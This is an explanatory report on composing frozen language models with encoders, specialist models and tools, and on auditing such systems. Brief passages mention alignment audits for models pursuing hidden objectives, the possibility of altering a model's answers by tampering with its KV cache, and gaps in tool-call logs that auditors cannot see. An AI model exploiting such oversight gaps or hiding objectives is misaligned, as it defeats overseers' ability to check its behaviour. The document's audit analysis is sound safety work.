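# Joining frozen language models to other models and tools, and whether the result can be audited

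## How a frozen language model is joined to other models and tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training. The usual way to give it a new ability is to train it further, which changes these weights. Engineers can also leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to something that already has the ability, such as an image-recognition model, a model trained on a rare language, a calculator or a database. The connection usually has some trained weights of its own, but far fewer than the models it joins.

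A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while engineers train something else around it. In a composed system, the anchor model is the general language model that produces the final output. An attached model is a second model, often specialised, whose internal states are passed to the anchor. The connector is the set of trained weights that converts those states into a form the anchor can use.

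### One short sentence through a model

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "The best pet is a" as an example. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of these five words is one token, the model replaces them with five vectors, each a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state for "pet" carries little more than the word itself. Further up, it also reflects "The best" but not "is a", because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

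*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer's two steps. Self-attention mixes information across the tokens, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. Self-attention is the only place where one token affects another, so it is the natural place to bring in information from outside.

For each token, self-attention multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Laus and colleagues gloss the query as the information a token needs, the key as what it offers and the value as the content it contributes. At the last token, "a", the layer multiplies the query against the key of each of the five tokens, scales the five scores, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

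score for token i = (query · key i) / √d

weight on token i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

Here d is the length of a key. The result is the average of the five values under those weights. If "pet" had a weight of 0.7, its value vector would make up seven tenths of that average. The layer adds the result to the hidden state of "a" instead of replacing it. This matters later because an added vector can be scaled down, even to zero.

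After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at "a" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary to get a probability for each possible next token. Perhaps "dog" has the highest probability. The program appends it and runs the model again on the resulting six tokens.

The keys and values for the first five tokens have not changed, so the model stores them in the KV cache (K for keys, V for values) instead of computing them again. Engineers call the first pass over the prompt prefill and the token-by-token writing afterwards decode. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation needed for prefill, notes that the cache grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers. In a model of 32 layers, with one key and one value per token per layer, our five tokens leave 160 key-value pairs, and "dog" adds 32 more. During decode, the model has access to the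 earlier text only through the cache, so anyone who can alter the cache can alter the model's answer without changing the prompt.

Cross-attention uses the same arithmetic as self-attention, but the queries come from one model's hidden states and the keys and values come from another's. Suppose the sentence comes with a photograph of a rabbit, which a vision model has turned into 64 vectors. A cross-attention layer compares the query at "a" with 64 keys made from those vectors and adds the matching values to the hidden state of "a", so the language model may now rate "rabbit" as a more likely next word than "dog".

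### Four kinds of connection

The simplest connection is a text interface. Shen's survey *LLM With Tools* (2024) describes how this works for a tool such as a calculator. The anchor model writes as usual until it produces a marker that opens a tool call, with the tool's name and input. A surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers can teach a model to do this by fine-tuning it on examples of tool calls, or by describing the tools in the prompt, which requires no training. An option between these is to keep the language model frozen and train a single vector for each tool, as in *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

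Two language models can work together in the same way, with the output of one pasted into the prompt of the other, and protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardise the messages. A person can read anything sent through a text interface. However, writing each message token by token slows the exchange, and Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cache-to-Cache* that ordinary wording loses much of what the sender's internal states held.

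A second design feeds the attached model's output into the anchor model's input as if it were extra words. Vision models suit this design well. A typical vision encoder cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each. An image 224 pixels square gives 196 patches. A projector, which may be a single matrix, converts each patch vector to the width of the language model's token vectors. If the encoder uses 1,000 numbers per patch and the language model uses 4,000 per token, the matrix has four million entries. The converted vectors go in front of the text, and the language model processes the whole sequence with its ordinary attention layers. Engineers train the projector on images paired with text. They run the joined system, measure how badly it predicts the text, and adjust only the projector to reduce the error.

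Nearly 200 extra tokens per picture is a burden, so some designs compress the image information before passing it to the language model. Vo (2026) describes one such design, BLIP-2, in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models. BLIP-2 keeps both the vision encoder and the language model frozen and places a small transformer between them. This transformer has a fixed set of trained query vectors, for instance 32. Each query vector gathers information from all the image patches by cross-attention, and a projector passes the 32 results to the language model. Vo says input designs in general need almost no change to the language model, but suspects that they are less flexible when words and image regions have to interact at several layers.

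Cross-attention between layers allows that interaction. Earlier vision-language models had used cross-attention too, but *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's laboratory DeepMind, introduced the version with a frozen language model. Flamingo freezes two pretrained models, a vision encoder and a Chinchilla language model. A newly trained module reduces each image to 64 vectors. New blocks between the language model's existing layers then apply cross-attention, with the text supplying the queries and the image vectors supplying the keys and values.

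Inserting untrained layers into a working model ought to wreck it. The new layers start with random weights, and the frozen layers above them cannot adapt to the noise. Flamingo's remedy is a gate. Each new layer adds its output to the hidden state h only after multiplication by a number:

new h = h + tanh(α) × (output of the new layer)

The designers set α to zero at the start. Since tanh(0) is zero, the new layers at first contribute nothing, and the joined model gives exactly the same output as the original language model. Training then moves α away from zero, separately for each layer, wherever information from the image improves the prediction. At α = 0.5, about 46% of the new layer's output gets through. Setting every gate back to zero would restore the original model. When the gates are not zero, only the weights of the old layers are frozen, and these layers apply the same arithmetic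 as before to hidden states that did not occur in their own training.

Flamingo's results made the design famous. Alayrac and colleagues tested it on 16 image and video tasks, with at most 32 worked examples in the prompt and no further training for the task. On six of them, the largest version beat the best systems trained specifically for the task. On iVQA, which asks about instructional videos, it scored 45.3 against 35.4. It did worse than the specially trained systems on most of the other tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On TextVQA, which asks about writing inside pictures, it scored 37.9 against 54.7.

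Flamingo's connector was also large in absolute terms. The largest version has 80 billion parameters (weights), of which 70 billion belong to the language model and most of the rest to the inserted layers. Training these layers took text and pictures from about 43 million web pages, plus more than two billion captioned images and 27 million short videos. Later work applied the idea to pairs of language models. For example, *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) placed cross-attention layers between two frozen language models.

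In the newest kind of connection, one model passes its KV cache to another. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes the general form. The sending model processes some text and builds its cache, a learned transformation converts that cache to fit the receiving model, and the receiver generates its answer from the converted cache and its own prompt. Copies of the same model can skip the conversion. Different models generally cannot, because their caches may differ in shape and the same number in the same position may mean different things. Unlike cross-attention, which adds layers to the anchor model so that it can use the attached model's representations, cache transfer needs no new layers, because the receiver's own attention treats the imported keys and values like any others in its cache.

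Joining different models may not always require training. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents CacheFuse, which takes a weighted average of two models' caches. The paper reports that this improved the receiving model whether the other model was larger or smaller, that the pair could do better than either model alone, and that the answer began sooner than when the models exchanged text. However, the method requires caches of identical dimensions, and the experiments cover only models from one family, Qwen3, which share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Models this closely related are the easiest case, and the paper leaves transfer between families, such as Qwen to Llama, to future work.

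### Other ways to add an ability

Fine-tuning continues training a model on new data and changes its weights. LoRA takes less computation because it keeps the original weight matrices and trains only a small, compressed correction to some of them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million entries, a typical correction might need 64,000 numbers. LoRA uses no second model, so the training data has to contain whatever the model is to learn. Weight merging arithmetically combines the weights of several models into one, and only that model has to be run afterward. Bansal and colleagues point out that the common merging methods need models of the same size or the same ancestry. A composed system keeps its parts intact and runs all of them, which takes extra computation.

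In practice, a language model may be frozen for only part of training. Joining a vision encoder to a language model has become common since Flamingo, and the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives encoder, projector and language model as the core of the standard design. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) finds that developers often keep components frozen while they train the layers in between. But according to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), developers of modern systems typically train the projector alone first, with the language model frozen, and then train the two together. The fact that a product accepts images is therefore weak evidence that its language model stayed frozen throughout training, and test results for the original text-only model may no longer apply to the one in the product.

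### What it means to audit such a system

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on AI audits that examine more than the model, and finds ambiguous terminology and little agreement on method. In this report, "audit" means finding out what a system can do, why it did what it did, and whether safety claims about it hold.

The first and last of these tasks correspond to evaluation and verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as measuring or analysing a system's properties, and verification as checking whether a particular claim is true. The paper's standard for an audit of the most advanced AI is stricter, requiring that independent outsiders do the work with deep access to information the company does not publish. The "why" is closer to an alignment audit. *Spilling the Beans*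 (2025) takes that term from Marks and colleagues, who used it to mean a systematic investigation of whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives.

The type of connection affects how easily an auditor can trace a fault. Suppose a composed system looks at a medical scan and names the wrong disease. The vision encoder may have missed the lesion, the connector may have distorted the encoder's output, or the language model may have ignored what it received. If the parts exchanged text, an auditor can read the messages and quickly narrow down the fault. If they exchanged hidden states or caches, the auditor has thousands of numbers per token and must work out how the receiving model used them. Testing the encoder and the language model separately is still easy, but Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in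 isolation and treats the finding as sufficient to judge the risk of the whole system.

People disagree about how far a composed system can be understood from its parts. Bansal and colleagues hold that composition can give a system abilities that neither of its parts has alone. Others hold that the same modular design makes oversight possible, because an auditor can understand the system by examining its parts and the records of what passes between them. By contrast, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) argues that individually safe components can together reach a forbidden capability, so no set of tests on the parts can certify the whole.

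## The view that composition adds abilities neither model has

The best-known argument for this view comes from CALM, short for Composition to Augment Language Models, which Bansal and colleagues at Google published in January 2024. CALM uses a connector similar to Flamingo's to join two frozen language models, a large general one and a small specialist. A company may have one strong general model and dozens of small ones for programming, medicine or local languages. Training the large model on all the specialist data is expensive, can damage abilities it already has, and may be impossible when the data belong to someone else. A connector would let the company join the large model to a small one without changing either and, if Bansal and colleagues are right, get abilities that neither has alone.

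All the experiments use PaLM 2, a family of models that Google introduced in 2023 and has since replaced. The scores are very low by current standards, so their absolute values no longer matter much, but the comparisons between the composed system and its parts still matter.

### How CALM works

Suppose the attached model and the anchor each have 32 layers. CALM takes the hidden states from every fourth layer of the attached model, which makes eight sets, and feeds each set into the anchor at one of eight evenly spaced layers. Both models read the same text.

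The attached model is smaller, so its hidden states usually contain fewer numbers than the anchor's. At each connection, a trained matrix (the projection) converts them to the anchor's width. A cross-attention layer follows, with queries from the anchor and keys and values from the projected states. CALM adds its output to the anchor's own hidden state:

new H_B = H_B + f_cross(f_proj(H_A), H_B)

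H_A and H_B are the hidden states of the attached model and the anchor at the chosen layers, f_proj is the projection, and f_cross is the cross-attention. The sum goes into the anchor's next layer. The equation has no gate like Flamingo's.

Engineers train the projection and cross-attention weights as they would a vision projector, by reducing errors in the predicted text. The error signal has to travel back through the anchor's layers, so whoever trains the connector needs the weights of both models, not just access to an online service that returns text.

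Each time the anchor writes a token, CALM also passes it to the attached model, and both models compute new hidden states. Flamingo did not need this step because a photograph stays the same while the model describes it, whereas a program changes as it is written. If the anchor has just opened a loop, a code model's most useful hidden states are probably those at the newest line, where it would itself be predicting what comes next. When Bansal and colleagues gave the attached model only the prompt, the score on HumanEval, a test of completing short Python functions, fell from 22.5% to 16.0%, slightly below the 16.4% of the anchor alone.

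The connector is small, though probably not as small as the paper suggests. An appendix works out its size for two older models, BERT-small and BERT-large, whose hidden states contain 512 and 1,024 numbers. For n connections between models of widths D_A and D_B, the formula for the new weights is

n × (D_A × D_B + 3 × D_B²)

Four connections have about 15 million weights in total, which the appendix gives as 1.5% of an anchor with one billion. But that billion counts the 30,000-token vocabulary table once for every layer, and a model normally has only one such table. Counting it once reduces the anchor to about 0.3 billion weights and raises the connections' share to about 5%.

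Bansal and colleagues estimate in the conference version of the paper that training the connector takes 5.6% as much compute as fine-tuning the anchor. They assume that the composed system has 1.12 times the anchor's weights and needs 5% of the data, and 1.12 × 0.05 = 0.056. On the same assumptions, training the specialist as well would add about 10%.

The paper also argues that CALM preserves the anchor's existing abilities because its weights stay intact. As with Flamingo, however, frozen weights guarantee only that engineers can recover the original anchor by switching the connector off. While the connector is running, it alters the anchor's hidden states even on inputs unrelated to the specialist's subject, so only tests can show whether the composed system still does what the anchor did.

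### Arithmetic with code words

The most persuasive experiment uses an artificial task. Bansal and colleagues took 25,000 short strings of two to six characters and gave each one a random whole number between 1 and 25,000. The paper calls the strings keys and the numbers values, but this section calls the strings "code words" to avoid confusion with the keys and values of attention. The researchers then generated expressions that add, subtract and multiply three to six code words. If three code words stand for 10, 22 and 24, the expression "first + second − third" becomes 10 + 22 − 24, which equals 8.

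Bansal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model, the attached model, to replace code words with their numbers, but not to calculate. The anchor was a larger PaLM 2 model that could do arithmetic reasonably well but had never seen the code words. The connector's training examples covered about 5,000 code words, or 20% of the total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column shows a control that replaced the trained attached model with one that had random weights. This control appears in the slides for a conference talk but not in the paper.

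| Task | Attached model | Anchor model | Composed system | Composed system, untrained attached model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace code words with numbers | 98.1 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 25.6 |
| Arithmetic on numbers | 4.2 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Arithmetic on code words | 0.7 | 0.0 | 84.3 | 20.3 |

Each model alone fails at arithmetic on code words, because only the specialist has the numbers the words stand for and only the anchor can calculate. Together they get 84.3% right. LoRA could not match this from the same examples, because 20,000 of the numbers do not appear in them.

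The paper and slides do not make clear what data the connector was trained on. The paper's method section describes the training examples as arithmetic on a subset of the code words. The experiment section says they came from the substitution data, where the correct output is "10 + 22 − 24" and the answer, 8, never appears. The slides show a mixture of ordinary text from PaLM's training data, substitutions, and arithmetic on 20% of the code words, with the steps written out.

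If the connector had been trained only on substitutions, it would have let the composed system solve a kind of problem on which nobody had trained that system. If the examples included worked arithmetic on 5,000 code words, the system had practised the task and only had to extend it to other code words. The slides, which are the most detailed account, suggest that it had practised, and so do the scores. The composed system did better at arithmetic on code words (84.3%) than on plain numbers (72.0%), although the code-word task seems to contain the plain one. Practice in the code-word format could explain this.

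Even so, extending the task to unseen code words is a real result. The numbers are random, so the system cannot work out an unseen word's number without access to the specialist. The researchers kept the training expressions out of the test, but not necessarily the code words in them. In the control with an untrained model in place of the specialist, the system could have got a code word's number only from the connector's training examples, and it still made 25.6% of the substitutions correctly. Perhaps a quarter of the test expressions, then, used only code words from the training set. If the full system solved all of these, it must also have solved nearly four-fifths of the others to reach 84.3%. That is good evidence that the connector was fetching numbers stored only in the attached model.

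### Rare languages

Real tasks do not divide so neatly between two models. In the language experiments, the specialist was a small PaLM 2 model trained further on text in about 1,000 languages, many of them rare online. Bansal and colleagues connected it to a larger PaLM 2 model and trained the connector on about 5% of the same text. They then tested translation into English on the FLORES-200 benchmark using chrF1, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the reference translation.

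CALM did better than the anchor on 175 of 192 languages. For the ten languages the paper details, the average score was 37.2 for the specialist, 41.7 for the anchor and 46.1 for CALM. The score for Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, rose from 32.6 with the anchor to 44.1 with CALM. The gains were larger for rarer languages.

The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the anchor on the specialist's entire corpus. They claim in the paper's introduction that CALM outperforms this version, but it does not do so on translation, where the fine-tuned model averaged 48.2 on the ten languages, and 62.1 against CALM's 60.5 on the full set. However, CALM improved on the anchor in slightly more languages, 175 against 171, with much less training of the large model.

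The claim does hold for mathematics. The researchers machine-translated GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, into 25 rare languages. The specialist answered only 4.5% of these problems correctly. The anchor averaged 18.6%, the fine-tuned anchor 19.8% and CALM 21.4%. CALM beat the anchor in 20 of the 25 languages, tied in one and did worse in four.

The contrast is sharper in common languages. On the same kind of problem in ten common languages, including English, Chinese and German, the anchor averaged 28.0%. Fine-tuning on rare languages reduced this to 25.6%, with a loss in every language. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older abilities. According to slides by Bansal and colleagues, the fine-tuning data even included some of PaLM 2's original training text, a common precaution against forgetting. CALM averaged 31.8% and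 improved on the anchor in all ten languages.

This is the paper's best evidence that composition can preserve the anchor's old abilities in practice, but it is weaker evidence that doing so requires a second model. LoRA, which also leaves the original weights frozen, improved on the anchor in 9 of 11 common languages, while CALM did so in all 11 and full fine-tuning in 1. Some of CALM's gains are also hard to attribute to the specialist's knowledge. Accuracy on German problems rose from 43.2% to 49.2%, although the specialist alone solved 7.2% of them and its extra training was on rare languages. The connector's own training data included some text in common languages, which may account for part of the rise.

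### Code

For programming, Bansal and colleagues trained the small model on open-source code from GitHub and the connector on 7% of that code. Besides HumanEval, they tested on MBPP, where the model writes a short program from a description in words, and CodeXGLUE, where it explains a piece of code. In the abstract, they report a 40% relative improvement over the anchor and call the result "on-par with fully fine-tuned counterparts".

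The 40% figure is roughly the relative gain on HumanEval, where the score rose from 16.4% to 22.5%. The relative gain was 13% on MBPP and about 1% on code explanation. Using the anchor as the baseline also makes the HumanEval gain look larger, since the small specialist alone scored 19.5%.

Whether CALM is on par with fine-tuning, as claimed, depends on the test. On HumanEval the fine-tuned anchor scored 24.3%, close to CALM. On MBPP the fine-tuned anchor scored 43.0%, CALM 32.2% and the anchor alone 28.6%, so CALM's improvement was a quarter of fine-tuning's. On code explanation CALM scored higher because fine-tuning lowered the anchor's score from 30.4 to 18.9 for Python and from 28.8 to 20.2 for JavaScript, while leaving it about level in the four other programming languages. A developer who only wanted a model for writing code would have chosen fine-tuning, but one who also needed readable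 explanations might have preferred CALM.

### How much of the gain needs the specialist?

A connector adds trained weights to the anchor, and these might improve results regardless of which model it connects to. Bansal and colleagues tested this by replacing the specialist with the same small PaLM 2 model without its special training, and then with an untrained model with random weights. They also trained LoRA on the same examples as the connector, with the same number of new weights. The table compares these results with those of the anchor and the fully fine-tuned version. The CodeXGLUE row gives chrF1 scores, with the anchor's averaged over six programming languages, and the other rows give percentages.

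| Test | Anchor alone | CALM | CALM, unspecialised attached model | CALM, untrained attached model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 25 rare languages | 18.6 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval | 16.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| MBPP | 28.6 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 43.0 |
| CodeXGLUE | 32.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 | 29.0 |

Most of CALM's gain on HumanEval did not require a trained specialist. Connecting the anchor to an untrained model, which contains no knowledge of code, raised its score from 16.4% to 20.1%, or 3.7 of the 6.1 points that CALM gained. The untrained model's random weights produce scrambled hidden states, but these still differ from one input to the next, so the connector can presumably use them and act as extra trainable layers. HumanEval has only 164 problems. The anchor solved about 27 of them, the system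 with the untrained model 33 and CALM 37, so the part of the gain that depended on the specialist was about four problems. The paper gives no margins of error.

On MBPP, by contrast, the system did slightly worse than the anchor alone with either the untrained or the unspecialised model, so the whole gain of 3.6 points needed the specialist. The specialist also helped most in translation, though the difference was clearer in the number of languages improved than in the average score. The system beat the anchor in 175 languages with the specialist, 115 with the unspecialised model and 43 with the untrained one, while the average scores were 60.5, 59.2 and 58.8 respectively.

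In their preprint, Bansal and colleagues concluded that the gains came from using the attached model "and not the added" weights. They changed this to "not just the additional" weights in the conference version, a wording that fits the numbers better.

CALM outperformed LoRA on every task except code explanation, where they tied. On GSM8K in rare languages, though, LoRA reached 20.9% without a second model, half a point below CALM. The comparison is fair in that both methods added the same number of weights and used the same examples. However, CALM also used a model trained on the entire specialist corpus, while LoRA was trained on 5% to 7% of it. The paper does not test LoRA trained on the whole corpus, which would be a stronger baseline because it might learn more of the specialist knowledge without the forgetting.

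### Later attempts

Google did not release the PaLM 2 weights, so outsiders can repeat the method but not the original experiments. Two public implementations make replication easier, though neither is itself a replication. Google DeepMind published a library that connects any two models of its open Gemma family, and an independent PyTorch version dates from January 2024, according to the *calm-pytorch* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

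The closest thing to an outside test is a finance study by Tanabe, Hirano and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Financial Domain Adaptation of Language Models via Model Augmentation*. They joined two Japanese models with 14 billion weights each. The anchor had been trained to follow instructions, and the attached model had been further trained on about 8 million financial documents. In the original experiments, the connector learned from part of the specialist's own training data, which is a weakness because an outsider who wants to use a company's specialist model may not have that data. Tanabe and colleagues instead used a separate set of 1,490 questions and answers, mostly from Japanese government websites, to train their connector, and set some aside for validation.

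GPT-4 then graded the answers in 360 two-turn conversations on what the paper describes as a 10-point scale. The anchor averaged 0.043, the financial model 0.188, LoRA 0.521 and CALM 0.711. The ranking supports CALM, but every score is close to the bottom of the scale because both original models often produced an end-of-text marker immediately, writing nothing. For instance, when asked about a friend's tip for a guaranteed profit, both gave empty answers, while the LoRA and CALM versions advised against it. CALM still scored zero or nearly zero in about half the categories.

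Tanabe and colleagues attribute CALM's lead to the financial knowledge in the attached model. That knowledge may contribute, but much of the improvement could come from the system learning to start writing. LoRA, which had no access to the financial model, achieved about 70% of the gain. The study has no control with an unspecialised or untrained attached model, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It did find that the position of the connection matters. With a single connection instead of one every four layers, CALM scored 0.244 when the connection was in the middle of the models, 0.093 near the top and 0.053 at the bottom.

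In CALM, information passes from the attached model to the anchor, and the anchor affects the attached model only through the tokens it writes. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) departs further from this design. It describes two frozen models that run side by side and alter each other's hidden states. One writes for the user while the other reasons and operates external tools. Again, only the connection is trained.

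Connecting models does not reliably produce something better than either of them. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the first layers of one frozen model, converted the hidden states with a trained adapter, and finished with the remaining layers of another. The models were Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent model that carries forward a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. They had the same tokenizer, depth and width, which made them easier to join. The combinations answered multiple-choice questions, and one cut the transformer's cache by 84.4% with no significant loss of accuracy relative to RWKV alone. None matched the accuracy of Pythia, the stronger of the two models. The results show that a connector can carry usable information between two models without making the pair more capable than the better one. They are only indirect evidence about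 CALM, which keeps every layer of both models, because each combination here discards layers from both.

### A new ability or better use of an old one

On most of these tests, the anchor could already do the task to some degree and CALM raised its score, which is an improved ability rather than a new one. An ability is new if the composed system has it and neither model does. Low scores for the two models don't prove that they lack an ability, because a model may have one and fail to show it, as the Japanese anchor did whenever it stopped before the first word.

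Bansal and colleagues present an example from their code experiments as a case where CALM is right and neither model alone is. The task was to describe a function that fetches a list of positions. The specialist wrote "Positions of specified instruments", the anchor wrote "Get all positions", and CALM wrote "Returns a list of positions", which matches the reference exactly. The anchor's answer is close to the reference, so it is hardly evidence that the anchor could not read the function. The paper does label its examples as cherry-picked.

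Arithmetic on code words comes much closer to a new ability, because neither model could have done it with better prompting unless someone put the numbers into the prompt. A text interface can do this, and the slides by Bansal and colleagues include that comparison. The attached model rewrites the expression with numbers, and the anchor calculates the answer from that text. This gets 72.3% right, against 84.3% for CALM. So the two models together have an ability that neither has alone, but most of it is available without any learned connection.

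The figure of 72.3% is exactly the product of the specialist's 98.1% on substitution and the anchor's 73.7% on arithmetic, so it may be a calculation and not a measurement. Either way, separate tests of the two models would have been enough to predict it, but not CALM's extra 12 points. That gain also depended on how the questions were worded. When the researchers reworded them, CALM scored 66.4% on one set and the text relay scored 51.0%. On a harder set, both systems failed most of the time, and CALM led by less than three points, 30.3% to 27.6%.

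Stronger evidence for a new ability would require a task that each model fails even after LoRA training on the connector's examples, and that a text relay between the same models also fails. The composed system must succeed on questions that require information absent from the connector's training data. It should then fail when researchers substitute an untrained model, or when they run a mismatch test by supplying the specialist's hidden states from a different question. Code words and whole numbers are a poor choice for this experiment because they are easy to write down. A specialist whose information is hard to put into words would be a better choice, since its hidden states might carry something that a text message would lose.

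## The view that composed systems can be audited through their parts and records

There is a good case that a composed system is easier to oversee than a single model retrained for the same job. Fine-tuning spreads a new ability across billions of weights, and nobody can identify or remove the ones that hold it. Composition keeps the ability in a separate part that joins the anchor model at known points. An auditor can examine the part, its connections to the anchor and the information that passes through them, though information that is hard to put into words is also hard to audit.

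### The case for auditing by parts

Composition does not change a frozen model's weights, so earlier test results still apply if the model also receives the same kind of input. A text interface comes close to meeting this condition, because the anchor receives a tool's result as a few more words in its prompt. A connector like CALM's does not meet it, because it changes the anchor's hidden states directly. The argument therefore needs other support when the connections are learned.

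The best argument for this view may be that engineers can remove the connector. An auditor can then run the same prompts with and without the attached model and attribute any systematic difference to the connection. Removal is also a quick remedy if the attached model is faulty. Developers can also undo fine-tuning if they kept the old weights, but they lose everything it added. For example, a company that fine-tuned one model on law and medicine together could not remove only the medicine, as it could if it had trained a separate connector for each.

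Connectors are also small, which limits how much they can store but not how much can pass through them. In CALM's code-word experiment, the connector delivered thousands of numbers stored only in the attached model. An auditor therefore has to examine the attached model to know what a connector can supply.

Tools allow firmer control. The program that runs them can block any call to a tool outside an approved list, whatever the model writes. It can also log each call, with the name of the tool, the input, the result and the time. For a calculator, this log gives an auditor nearly everything they need, since anyone can repeat the calculation. An approved list restricts much less when it includes a general tool, such as one that can run any command on a computer, because the model can use it to do what unlisted tools do.

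### How ToolkenGPT adds tools

ToolkenGPT is a useful test of this view because it gives a frozen model tools through trained weights, as a connector does, and still produces calls that a person can read. Hao and colleagues add one vector for each tool to the stored token vectors that the model compares with its last hidden state, h, and call each new entry a "toolken". The model then chooses among words and tools together:

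P(t) = exp(w_t · h) / sum of exp(w_u · h) over all words and tools u

Here w_t is the stored vector for the word or tool t. The hidden states of a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights contain 6,656 numbers, so the vectors for 13 tools contain about 87,000 trained numbers in total.

Suppose the model has to find the area of a square garden with sides of 16 feet and has written "The area is". Without tools, it might give the digit "2" a probability of 60%, "about" 30% and everything else 10%. If a tool named square is added and its score is high enough to take 75% of the probability, the other figures shrink to a quarter of their size, or 15%, 7.5% and 2.5%. The program picks the most likely token, which is the tool, and pauses ordinary text generation.

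The model still has to supply the input. The program copies the text so far into a second prompt, which contains worked examples of calls to square only. The model continues the pattern and writes 16 in brackets. The program runs square(16), gets 256 and puts that number into the original text. The model continues from "The area is 256", probably with "square feet". The log has one line, which records the tool square, the input 16 and the result 256.

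Under the formula, adding a tool divides every word's probability by the same factor, so the odds between any two words stay the same. In the example, "2" is twice as likely as "about" both before and after. This matters for an audit because, whenever the model does not call a tool, it chooses its next word exactly as the original model would from the same text. Deleting a tool's vector returns its probability to the words in their original proportions. Cross-attention connectors do not guarantee this, because they change h itself.

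To train the tool vectors, Hao and colleagues took sentences such as "the area is 256 square feet" and marked the "2" as the place where the model should have chosen the square tool. Training skips the "5" and the "6", which the tool would supply. Because the tool vectors are used only after the last layer, the error signal does not have to travel back through the frozen model, unlike in CALM. For a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, training took two minutes on one consumer graphics card. LoRA took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards and scored 62% on one-step arithmetic problems, compared with 55% for the tool vectors.

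### Arithmetic, facts and household plans

The experiments date from 2023 and use the first LLaMA models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Hao and colleagues tested arithmetic on two sets of problems. GSM8K-XL has 568 school word problems, with the numbers made larger, and needs only the four basic operations. FuncQA has 68 one-step and 60 multi-step problems and needs 13 operations, including powers and square roots. The researchers trained the FuncQA vectors on only 611 one-step examples, generated with ChatGPT. They compared ToolkenGPT with ReAct, a method that lists the tools in the prompt and demonstrates some of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

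| Method | GSM8K-XL, 4 tools | FuncQA, one step, 13 tools | FuncQA, several steps, 13 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no tools | 17 | 55 | 9 |
| LLaMA, worked examples, no tools | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| LLaMA with ReAct | 32 | 57 | 6 |
| LLaMA with ToolkenGPT | 33 | 73 | 15 |

The trained vectors were hardly better than a prompt when there were four familiar operations, but they helped a good deal when there were 13, partly because the ReAct prompt could fit demonstrations of only some of the tools. When the researchers gave ReAct the same separate prompt for filling in inputs, its one-step score rose only from 57% to 60%, so most of ToolkenGPT's lead came from choosing the right tool. ToolkenGPT still solved only nine of the 60 harder problems (15%).

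In the second experiment, each of 234 tools looked up one kind of fact in the database Wikidata. One takes a competition, such as the 2005-06 FA Cup, and returns the winner, Liverpool. A LLaMA model of 13 billion weights answered about 20% of the questions from memory. In a test with 30 tools, ToolkenGPT reached 56% after training on ten real examples per tool and 95% after 40. With examples written by ChatGPT, the scores were 36% and 52%. Prompting did worse on the larger sets because the model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, enough to demonstrate at most 30 tools.

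The third experiment used a simulator called VirtualHome and treated 58 household actions and objects as tools. After training on 247 tasks, ToolkenGPT wrote plans that reached the right final state in 34 of 50 new tasks. Ordinary prompting succeeded in 10, and the best alternative in 19. The comparison is uneven, since the prompted model was given only three example plans. When the instructions for one task mentioned sitting at a desk, the other methods had the simulated person sit on the desk, which the simulator does not allow, while ToolkenGPT used a chair.

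ToolkenGPT learned that rule from its training examples and stores it only as numbers in a vector. This makes the rule harder to audit than one written in a prompt, where anyone can read what developers told the model about a tool.

Current models mostly work from such descriptions. Developers train a model to use tools in general, then list each tool's name, purpose and permitted inputs in the prompt. The model responds with a structured call. Prompts can now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the shortage of space that made ToolkenGPT attractive has largely gone. The calls produce the same kind of log as before, and people can again read the instructions for each tool.

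### What a tool record leaves out

A log of calls has no entry for a call the model should have made but didn't. Hao and colleagues list missed calls among ReAct's typical errors, along with wrong tools and inputs. An auditor can see a wrong tool or input in the log, but can discover a missed call only by checking the answer.

The log also does not show why the model chose a tool. With ToolkenGPT, an auditor can recompute every tool's score and see how close the second-highest score was. But the scores depend on the hidden state h, and the log does not connect the numbers in h to anything in the prompt. If a model looks up someone's home address, the log contains the lookup but not what the address was for.

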